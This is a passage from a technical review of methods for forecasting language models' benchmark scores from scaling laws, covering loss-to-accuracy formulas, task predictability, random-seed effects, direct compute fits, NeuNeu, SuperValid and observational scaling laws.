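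All these results depend on how the tester poses the questions. In the team's main experiments, the tester computes the model's loss on the text of each possible answer and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. OpenAI's MMLU score for GPT-4 comes from a different format, in which the model sees all the options and names a letter. Small models do no better than chance in the letter format. The OLMo 7B model began to improve rapidly after about 70,000 training steps and the 13B model after about 20,000, and each began to improve on every benchmark at the same time. At six operations per parameter per token, both had by then used 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, six or seven times as much as the largest model in the ladder. Two runs are too few to establish a threshold, but too little training compute may explain why the ladder gave no useful signal.

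To forecast scores in the letter format, Bhagia's team fitted the sigmoid to the target models' own early checkpoints, saved after the rapid rise. The forecasts for MMLU were then only 0.3 and 0.4 points off. But they required about half of the 7B model's training run and a quarter of the 13B model's, so they could not have informed the decision to start either run.

The same ladder predicted the scores of a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters fairly well, using only 0.45% as much compute as that model's training. Errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

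### What developers choose to forecast and publish

Of the three developers, only OpenAI describes registering its forecast. Meta says its method can produce a forecast before pretraining begins, but gives no date for its own. The work by Bhagia's team is closer to a backtest, because the team took the settings for its ladder from the 7B target model and gave that model some extra training to make the two comparable.

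The team compared three intermediate quantities: the loss on correct answers, a version of that loss that also accounts for wrong answers, and the loss on C4. The C4 loss gave the smallest errors on average, about 2 points for the 7B model compared with about 4 for the loss on correct answers. The team still recommended the loss on correct answers as the general choice, partly because it worked better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. If the researchers had picked the best quantity for each benchmark after seeing the results, they could have reported an average error of about 1 point for the 7B model, but they published all three sets of errors, including misses of 10 points and more.

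Developers don't have to publish all their forecasts. OpenAI showed one difficulty group out of six and Meta showed one benchmark, and outsiders would not know if either had made other forecasts that failed. Three forecasts on chosen tasks also cannot show how often the approach would work on tasks in general. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

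The forecasts for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 also concern base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The OLMo 2 models whose scores were predicted had not completed the second stage of pretraining. Leaving out post-training may not have mattered much in 2023, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after it. It matters more for reasoning models, whose developers also have to forecast the results of reinforcement learning. Late changes to the training data can also affect small and large models differently. When Meta added practice problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, at the end of pretraining, its 8B model's score on that benchmark rose by 24%. The 405B model's gain was negligible, and would have been hard to predict from the 8B model's improvement.

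OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions of capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. No registered benchmark forecast for a later OpenAI model appears to be public, and developers' forecasts of any kind from 2025 and 2026 seem to be scarce. The most detailed is from ByteDance, where Xu and colleagues used eight smaller models to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. Their method extends OpenAI's sorting by difficulty by grouping questions according to how the small models' pass rates change with size. Its predictions were off by 1.55 points on average and 2.68 at most. A method based on OpenAI's pass-rate extrapolation, applied to the full benchmarks, was off by 5.0 points on average and by 8.8 on MATH. OpenAI's success may therefore owe a good deal to its restriction to suitable problems.

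Xu's team does not describe registering its forecast either, and its result depends on choices that it compared on the same model whose scores it was predicting. Three other ways of grouping the questions gave average errors between 2.5 and 3.1 points. When the team applied its groups to a model with a different architecture, the average error was 3.1 points, and the error on a set of programming problems was 8.1 points.

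Marin, an open project for developing language models, has clearly registered forecasts in advance, but its most prominent published results concern loss. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's page for one model in the Delphi series, a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi model. That model used 10^23 FLOP, 300 times as much compute as the forecast did. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps, but the 0.2% figure does not apply to those forecasts.

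Marin registered another loss forecast in 2026, which Liang (2026) announced in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The model has 129 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 before the run started, and the finished model's loss was lower. Although a lower loss is better, the difference still counts as an error in the forecast.

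## Whether task scores follow from loss

Loss forecasts such as Marin's would double as capability forecasts if a model's loss determined its scores on tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, argued that it nearly does, provided one averages over many tasks. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text: C4 and RefinedWeb, which come from the web, and RedPajama, a mixture that also includes computer code. They then related the share of questions a model gets wrong, Err, to its loss L on C4 text held out from training:

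Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from fitting the curve to smaller models. With invented values of 0.9, 3 and 0.8, a loss of 3.0 gives an error rate of 63%, a loss of 2.5 gives 49%, and a loss of 2.0 gives 29%. To forecast the error rate of a model not yet trained, the team first predicted its loss from its compute and its ratio of training tokens to parameters, then put that loss into the formula.

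The forecast for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama came within 0.05% of its actual error rate, averaged over 17 tasks. The forecast was based on models that used a twentieth of the compute. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. The table gives each miss for three models of that size, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

| Training text | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
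|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14 | 28.96 | 15.01 | 16.80 | 79.58 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.21 | 14.39 | 8.44 | 25.73 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.06 | 16.55 | 1.92 | 81.96 |

If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a miss of 80% means the forecast was 54% or 6%. The average is easier to predict, probably because the irregularities of single tasks partly offset one another. The 0.05% miss also seems partly due to luck, since it grew to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. Fitting the curve for task error also took about eleven times as much compute as fitting the one for loss. Most people who want a capability forecast want to know about a particular task, but the team left the prediction of single tasks to future work.

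### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the same results one task at a time in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Gadre's team had tested its models on 46 tasks but averaged scores from only the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points. Lourie's team examined all 46 and counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in Gadre's formula. The team sorted the tasks by the shape of their plots and states no numerical cut-off, so another researcher might classify borderline tasks differently.

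Eighteen tasks, or 39%, met the criterion. The team divided the other 28 into five groups. In inverse scaling, scores fall as the loss improves. In nonmonotonic scaling, they change direction, as they did on CommonsenseQA. Scores on some tasks improve, but too noisily to extrapolate, and scores on others show no trend. In breakthrough scaling, scores stay flat and then rise steeply, as the OLMo 2 models' scores did on multiple-choice questions answered by letter.

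A task can also change groups when a different team runs the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Of the ten tasks the two projects shared, three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The projects had used different prompts and model designs, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices. MMLU improved in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noisiness. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide's results because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared over the wider range of Gadre's models.

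### The text on which the loss is measured

To compare models trained on different data, a researcher has to measure their loss on a common text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues tried C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was measured on code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, while the C4 models did so when it was measured on code.

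The code in RedPajama probably explains this. Suppose one model is trained on C4 and another on RedPajama, which contains much more code. Both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 on C4, but on code the C4 model's loss might be 2.5 and the RedPajama model's 1.5. Someone who plots scores against loss on code will see the C4 model reach 50% at a much higher loss, and may conclude that training on C4 gives better scores at a given loss, even though the same two models look equal when plotted against loss on C4.

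A developer choosing between training datasets can avoid this problem by comparing task scores at equal compute, as long as the small models score above chance. Anyone converting a loss forecast into a score still faces it, because the conversion holds only for a particular combination of training data, common text and task.

### Probability on the wrong answers

Even with all three fixed, the loss on the right answer does not reflect the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the steps from that loss to a multiple-choice score. A model assigns a log-probability to the text of each option. Exponentiating this gives a probability, which is usually small because the model could have continued with any other text. The tester divides each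 option's probability by the total for all the options to get its share, and marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

Consider a question that asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and three models of increasing size. The probabilities are invented.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (right) | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.200 |
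| Oxygen | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| Nitrogen | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Helium | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.61 |
| Share of the right answer | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Result | correct | wrong | correct |

The loss on the right answer, carbon dioxide, falls steadily from left to right. The medium model gives carbon dioxide three times the probability that the small model does, but still gets the question wrong because its probability for oxygen is nine times the small model's. A forecaster who had perfectly predicted the medium model's loss on the right answer could not have foreseen that it would get the question wrong.

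Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely several measures of performance tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left rank correlations unchanged, because it doesn't change the order of the models. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring answers only as right or wrong reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

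The Brier score tracked compute only about as well as the right answer's share of the probability did, because it is calculated from the same shares. This limits how much forecasters can gain from the argument that smoother metrics make sudden jumps disappear, since a score can change gradually and still depend on probabilities that nobody has forecast.

These fluctuations may not average out, even over thousands of questions. Suppose a model gives the right option a 40% probability on every question in a four-option test. The three wrong options then average 20% each, but the score depends on how the remaining 60% is divided among them. If it is always spread evenly, the model scores 100%. If one wrong option always gets 50%, the model scores zero.

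Real models fall between these extremes, and the balance may shift gradually as they grow. Bhagia's team forecast the OLMo 2 models' MMLU accuracy to within about 1% without modelling the wrong options. The correlations on single questions therefore show where forecast errors can come from, but not how large they will be in a benchmark average. The explanation also applies only to multiple-choice tests. A HumanEval problem has no list of wrong answers, and its score depends on whether the program runs correctly.

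One remedy is to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so this may be possible. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate the trend for each option of each question.

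### When the training data stay the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the conditions under which loss is a dependable guide. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and related a model's loss on general text, L_x, to its loss on the right answers of a task, L_y:

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach on each, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team changed one ingredient of training at a time, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once, or settings such as the learning rate made almost no difference, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made a small one. Even replacing the transformer, the standard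 design for language models, with Mamba, which works quite differently, moved the curve only slightly.

Two Llama models with 417 million parameters illustrate the size of the effect. Each was trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from C4 and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five collections of general text. On the right answers to five benchmarks, the C4 model's average loss was 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 4.04. Most of that gap came from MMLU, where the C4 model's loss was 5.33 and the FineWeb-Edu model's was 2.24. The C4 model was also somewhat worse on the two ARC tests, but slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an average task loss of 3.88, which was 0.16 lower than that of the Llama model trained on the same data, whereas the two Llama models differed by 0.74.

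This is strong evidence about loss on right answers, but not about accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that their curve fits Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge well even though Mamba never scored above chance on that benchmark. Schaeffer's team had already found loss on right answers to be predictable. Accuracy also depends on how the right answers compare with the wrong options, which the curve leaves out.

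*Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, extends the idea to accuracy. They compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. On several easy benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, both versions had about the same accuracy at the same loss. The paper concludes that researchers who keep the data fixed can compare model designs by loss alone, even when they cannot predict what capabilities a model will have at a given loss. It warns that this does not hold when the data changes.

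Forecasters can rarely hold training data fixed. Even Meta relied partly on Llama 2 models, which were trained on different data, when it forecast Llama 3 405B's performance. Outsiders who pool models from several companies are combining models trained on many different datasets, and they usually don't know what those datasets contain.

### Differences between random seeds

Task scores can also diverge from loss by chance, even when models share the same data and settings. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) varied only the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for models that could do the longer sums and one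 for models that mostly could not. On a similar counting task, scores improved steadily with size under one seed and jumped abruptly under another.

When scores fall into two clusters, gradual progress can look sudden. Suppose successful runs score 60%, failed runs score zero, and the chance of success at three model sizes is 10%, 50% and 90%. The average score rises from 6% to 30% to 54%, but a developer who trains one model at each size will probably see 0% at the smallest size, 60% at the largest, and either score at the middle size. A useful forecast gives both the probability that a run succeeds and the score if it does. Estimating that probability takes many runs, which no developer can afford at full scale.

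The same effect can make scores seem to get worse. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A similar cause might explain the noisy and nonmonotonic results on some of the 28 tasks, but nobody has retrained Gadre's models with many seeds to find out.

For a test closer to ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to random weights 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of 90% news text and 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format. The rest scored about 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters, so a strict scoring rule did not cause the split in scores. The loss on the training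 text had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups.

That seems to conflict with the stable curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who also included different seeds, but the two experiments examined different situations. Zhao's team deliberately chose a mixture near the point where the model could only just learn the format. All 80 copies scored at about chance or better when MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, as did all the copies of a model three times the size when the questions made up only 10%. Partly erasing a trained model is also a rough substitute for training 80 models from scratch. The experiments show that luck can matter near a threshold, but they provide little evidence about how much it matters for a frontier model, which is probably far past the threshold for most established benchmarks and near it for the newest ones.

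### How far to trust the 39%

The figure from Lourie and colleagues comes from small models, the largest of which, in Gadre's set, had 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the 28 irregular tasks would probably show a clear trend over a wider range of loss, as BoolQ did. But forecasters have to work from small models, so a task that shows a clear trend only at large scale remains hard to forecast.

Poor tuning can hide the scaling law for pretraining loss in small models, but it is a less likely explanation here because the study plots scores against loss instead of compute. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it should. If Mayilvahanan's team is right, though, it still performs about as well on tasks as expected for that loss, so it stays on the curve.

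These models also scored close to chance on many of the 46 tasks, and a score that comes mostly from guessing cannot follow any law. This must explain part of the result, but the tasks near chance were not exactly the same as the unpredictable ones. CommonsenseQA passed Gadre's filter for beating chance and was still nonmonotonic. Only 17 tasks passed, including CommonsenseQA, so at least two of the 18 predictable tasks must have failed the filter.

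Lourie and colleagues were also strict about the shape of the curve. They counted breakthrough tasks as failures because a sigmoid fits them better than a transformed straight line. Meta and Bhagia's team both used sigmoids with some success, so someone using them might be able to forecast more than 39% of the tasks. But Lourie's team tested how well curves fit existing results, which is easier than forecasting. They classed HellaSwag as having a clear scaling law, yet Gadre's HellaSwag forecasts missed by about 80% for two of the three training sets.

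Lourie's team took all its data from two existing projects and acknowledges that these may share biases it missed. It excluded one task, Social IQa, after finding a serious fault in the software that Gadre's team used, which had the wrong answers on file for that task. With only 46 tasks, the true share of predictable ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, even if the tasks were a random sample, which they are not.

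The researchers limit their conclusion to scaling laws "under current practice". They compare the situation to the early years of neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how to design and initialize them. Results on HellaSwag give some support for this optimism. Bhagia's team used the loss on the task's correct answers to predict the accuracy of the two OLMo 2 models, and missed by at most 2.5%. For a model that scores 80%, a miss of 2.5% is 2 points, or 10% of the error rate. Gadre's misses on the same benchmark were far larger, at about 80%, although Bhagia's team forecast across a larger gap in compute.

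## Newer methods for predicting task scores from training runs

One response to the trouble of converting loss into scores is to leave the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute. Their formula is close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-4:

−log Q = A/C^α

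In the formula, Q is accuracy on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Krajewski's team at Apple instead takes the logarithm of the average score, so its forecasts need no conversion afterward.

On multiple-choice tests the team first removes the effect of guessing:

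Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

It estimated Q_random by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. If guessing earns 25%, a score of 40% becomes a corrected accuracy, Q′, of 20%. If −log Q′ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a test score of 28% rises to 40%, 59%, 75% and then 86%, following the same S-shape as a sigmoid.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, mostly web text with some code and mathematics. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above chance, and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

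| Benchmark | Type of answer | Error in points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple choice | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| WinoGrande | multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | multiple choice | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| ARC-Easy | multiple choice | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| HellaSwag | multiple choice | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| LAMBADA | missing word | 2.6 | 3.5% |
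| HumanEval | program | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | short answer | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | short answer | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| GSM8K | worked solution | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| LBPP (programming problems) | program | 1.5 | 13.4% |

The simple formula's average error was 2.0 points, or 4.7%. A more flexible curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points, although it did better than the simple formula on six of the twelve benchmarks. The team did not include a no-change forecast, which might have done well on SciQ, where the models already scored about 93%.

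### Direct and two-step forecasts compared

Krajewski's team also made two-step forecasts for its own models, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. These forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 points when the second step used a straight line and 4.7 when it used a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. The direct formula's average error is lower here than in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain why. The six multiple-choice benchmarks in the table have an average error of 1.5 points on their own, so this comparison may have left out most of the harder tasks.

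The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to inaccuracies in the first step that the second step magnifies. They add that the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better than the direct ones did. On average, however, the two-step curves fitted worse, with typical errors of 1.7 to 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the direct formula. Magnified first-step errors are therefore probably not the whole explanation.

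Bhagia's team had found the opposite, with far larger errors for direct forecasts than for two-step ones. Much of the disagreement may arise because Bhagia's team forecast across a gap in compute more than ten times as wide, and small models provide much less information for fitting a direct curve when most of them score near chance. Oddly, though, Krajewski's two-step forecasts were no more accurate than those of Bhagia's team, despite the narrower gap. The benchmarks differ, but a better two-step method might have come closer to the direct formula's accuracy.

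The Apple team extended the formula in two directions. To cover models trained on more or less text for their size, it replaced compute with parameters N and training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

On held-out runs, which had either more compute or more tokens per parameter than any run in the fit, this missed by 1.8 points on average. The other extension covers repeated attempts at programming problems, where Q is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes:

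log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The last term allows extra attempts to help a larger model more than a smaller one. The error on HumanEval was 2.8 points. Few scaling formulas account for computation spent answering questions, so this is a useful addition, although repeated sampling uses that computation much more simply than a reasoning model does.

These constants all apply to one training recipe. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, they could fit the same formula to eight of the benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They also found that the fits were fragile below a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. A forecaster with only small models might not know whether they had passed that point.

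### Learning from past accuracy curves

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a formula. NeuNeu was trained to continue the accuracy curve of a language model that is still in training. Three of the researchers also worked on the earlier study that found that only 39% of tasks scale predictably.

NeuNeu estimates a model's accuracy on one task at a chosen later point in training, as a median with a range around it. Its inputs are the model's accuracy on that task at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probability that the model currently gives to each of 256,000 tokens in a fixed text.

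The separate probabilities contain information that is lost when the loss is averaged. Suppose model A gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and model B gives the first 25% and the second 100%. Their average losses are identical, but model B is better at predicting the second token and worse at predicting the first. If the second token comes from a piece of code, that difference may matter for a programming task.

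The team trained NeuNeu on 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 DataDecide runs. The runs covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. In the test, NeuNeu received the first 20% of each new run and predicted the rest, so its longest forecasts reached five times the compute already used.

The new runs included models trained with a different random seed and models trained on C4, which the team had kept out of NeuNeu's training data. They also included the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines the transformer's attention with recurrent layers. NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use a fitted sigmoid to predict accuracy from average loss.

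The next table gives errors in points for six of the tasks. The constant forecast is the average accuracy of the training runs on that task. LC-PFN is an existing general-purpose network for extending learning curves, and it was given the same 20% of each accuracy curve as NeuNeu.

| Task | Constant | Logistic | LC-PFN | NeuNeu without losses | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
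| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The researchers gave the logistic laws an advantage over NeuNeu by supplying only them with the true loss at the later checkpoint. But the logistic laws did not use the new model's own accuracies, and that omission seems to have mattered far more. A version of NeuNeu with no loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%. Adding the average loss to the accuracy curve gave no benefit.

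So most of the reduction from 3.56 to 1.99 points comes from watching the start of the run. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but scaling laws are meant to predict results before a run begins. The paper also lacks a no-change baseline, which would be hard to beat on tasks where a small model hardly improves after the first fifth of training. The MMLU row suggests this problem, since the logistic law was barely better than a constant even with perfect knowledge of the loss.

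NeuNeu's results on unfamiliar models are more impressive. The logistic laws' errors were about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid as on models that differed only in their random seed. This is roughly what Mayilvahanan's team would have predicted, since changing the training data shifts the curve relating loss to task performance. NeuNeu was much more accurate on these models. On 13 tasks left out of its training data, its error was also lower than that of logistic laws fitted to those tasks.

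NeuNeu's 80% intervals were also close to accurate, containing 77.6% of the results. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws and 50% for random guessing. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a disappointing run early, but can only get the forecast after the run has started.

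### Choosing text whose loss tracks ability

The choice of text on which to measure loss caused problems in earlier studies. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Ant Group, intended to produce better text. It starts from the questions in a group of related benchmarks, such as three mathematics tests. A language model lists the concepts and reasoning patterns that the questions require. The researchers search a large web collection for passages about each one, and a second language model discards the irrelevant passages. The first model then rewrites the rest into new questions, analyses and worked solutions at several levels of difficulty.

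This produced about 86,000 texts in six domains, covering 16 benchmarks. The team measures a model's loss L on the texts for one domain and relates it to the model's average score on that domain's benchmarks:

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

Here γ is the score from guessing, α sets the curve's steepness and β sets its midpoint. Averaging two or three benchmarks should remove some of the quirks of each, as averaging 17 tasks did for Gadre.

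Across open models from different developers, the mean squared error was 0.00151, or a typical miss of about 3.9 points. The rewriting reduced the error. In the knowledge domain, the typical miss was 2.6 points with the finished texts, 4.8 with the retrieved passages alone, and 8.5 when the team filled in the answers to the benchmark questions and measured the loss on those.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on one trillion tokens, then changed the mixture of training data and continued for another trillion. Loss on ordinary held-out text jumped at the change, which broke its relationship with the task scores. Loss on the new texts kept nearly the same relationship with the scores throughout. Many developers now change the data in the later stages of pretraining, so a measure that still tracks scores after the change would be valuable to forecasters.

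But this method improves measurement and does not yet provide a forecast. The errors appear to measure how well the curve fits models whose scores the team already had. The team also showed, with a series of small models, that loss on its texts falls smoothly as compute grows. Combining this relationship with the curve would give a two-step forecast, but the experiments test each step separately. The method is also somewhat circular because the texts are derived from the same benchmarks whose scores they are used to track, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may inherit the benchmarks' biases. They also note that different tokenizers split the texts differently, which makes losses less comparable across models.

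### Language models as forecasters of training runs

A researcher watching a training run uses the curve, the settings, perhaps the code, and their memory of how similar runs went. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 682 completed runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 of various kinds that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted eight later points on the curve.

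The researchers scored each forecast against the no-change baseline, which repeats the last value. A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means it was perfect. If the baseline missed a loss curve by 0.3 on average, a forecaster with a skill of 0.66 would miss it by about 0.1.

| Type of run | Best language model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.62 (LC-PFN) |
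| Reinforcement learning, mainly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 (best curve fitter) |
| Runs uploaded to Hugging Face | 0.31 (Claude Opus 5) | – |

The strongest language models predicted results more accurately than a baseline that assumed no change from the last observed value. This held for all three kinds of run, though their advantage shrank as the records became noisier or sparser. On smooth loss curves they were hardly better than LC-PFN, which had no background information about the experiments. On reward curves they were much better, and about a third of their advantage came from having the experiment's description and code. No forecaster reliably predicted which runs would eventually fail.

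Adding related runs to the prompt reduced errors on loss curves by about two-fifths, whereas giving the forecasting models a sandbox and a literature search made little difference. In a separate test, the researchers trained pairs of models with a change in the code that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead before the change took effect was correct for 46% of the pairs.

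The language models' forecasts were no better than the last observed value in one case, predicting a single AI agent's progress on a research task. But the models could still judge which tasks had the most room for progress when they saw all the runs on each task together.

Zhao, Li and colleagues fixed their main test sets before they evaluated any model, which is better practice than in most backtests. But the runs were public, so a language model may have been trained on some of the logs. The targets are also mostly training losses and rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning rewards are the most similar to benchmark scores, since they often record whether the model solved a problem.

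### Loss errors and score errors on the same runs

None of these four studies gives, in its main results, the errors of both loss and score forecasts for the same runs. Hu's team gave the logistic laws the true loss instead of forecasting it. Zhao's team scored forecasts of losses and rewards in the same way, but on different runs, and forecast skill depends partly on how much a curve moves after the first 20%. Krajewski and colleagues have released the losses and scores of all their models, so someone could make the comparison. Until then, the best comparison is still from the 2024 ladder, whose forecasts were off by about 6% for accuracy and 2% to 4% for loss on C4.

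Of these methods, only Krajewski's formula can predict a score before a training run begins. But it was tested in a backtest, which extrapolated to only 6.7 times the compute, whereas Marin's preregistered forecast of the Delphi model's loss extrapolated to 300 times. We can't infer from the backtest's 2-point error how large the error would be over a much larger increase in compute.

The gains are weaker outside multiple choice. In the Apple results, the average error was 1.5 points (1.9%) on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and 2.6 points (7.5%) on the other six. The latter result is still encouraging for tasks such as HumanEval and GSM8K, which the ladder did not cover. NeuNeu has so far worked only with classification tasks. Sun's team included programming and mathematics problems, but only in fits to known scores.

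A change of training recipe remains a problem for any method that works from small models, including loss forecasts. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run cut the squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%. They also found that small models are the hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A score forecast built on the same small models would presumably have the same errors, in addition to its own.

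Score predictions seem to have become closer in accuracy to loss predictions for established benchmarks, when one developer keeps to one recipe and forecasts less than a factor of ten ahead. Nobody has shown the same over the distances that loss forecasts cover. These methods also provide little evidence about post-training, which Krajewski's team left out. On reinforcement learning runs, the best forecaster had a fifth of the curve to work from, and its typical error was still 57% of the error from assuming no further change.

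## Observational scaling laws and their preregistered test

People outside large AI companies usually cannot train a series of small models, and often do not know how much compute a finished model used. Released models' scores on common benchmarks are easier to find. Ruan and colleagues tried to forecast from those scores without training any models, and called their formulas observational scaling laws.

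Some model families score much better than others with the same training compute, which is a problem for an outsider who plots every model's score against compute. Fitting each family separately avoids that problem but leaves only three to five models to fit in most families. When the team tried it with the Qwen1.5 and OPT families, each family's curve predicted one task accurately and missed on another.

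### Reducing many scores to three abilities

The method assumes that a model's scores on many benchmarks all reflect a few underlying abilities. With three abilities, S₁, S₂ and S₃, it consists of three equations:

B_i ≈ γ_i1·S₁ + γ_i2·S₂ + γ_i3·S₃

S_k ≈ θ_k·log C + ν_k

Y ≈ σ(β₁·S₁ + β₂·S₂ + β₃·S₃ + α)

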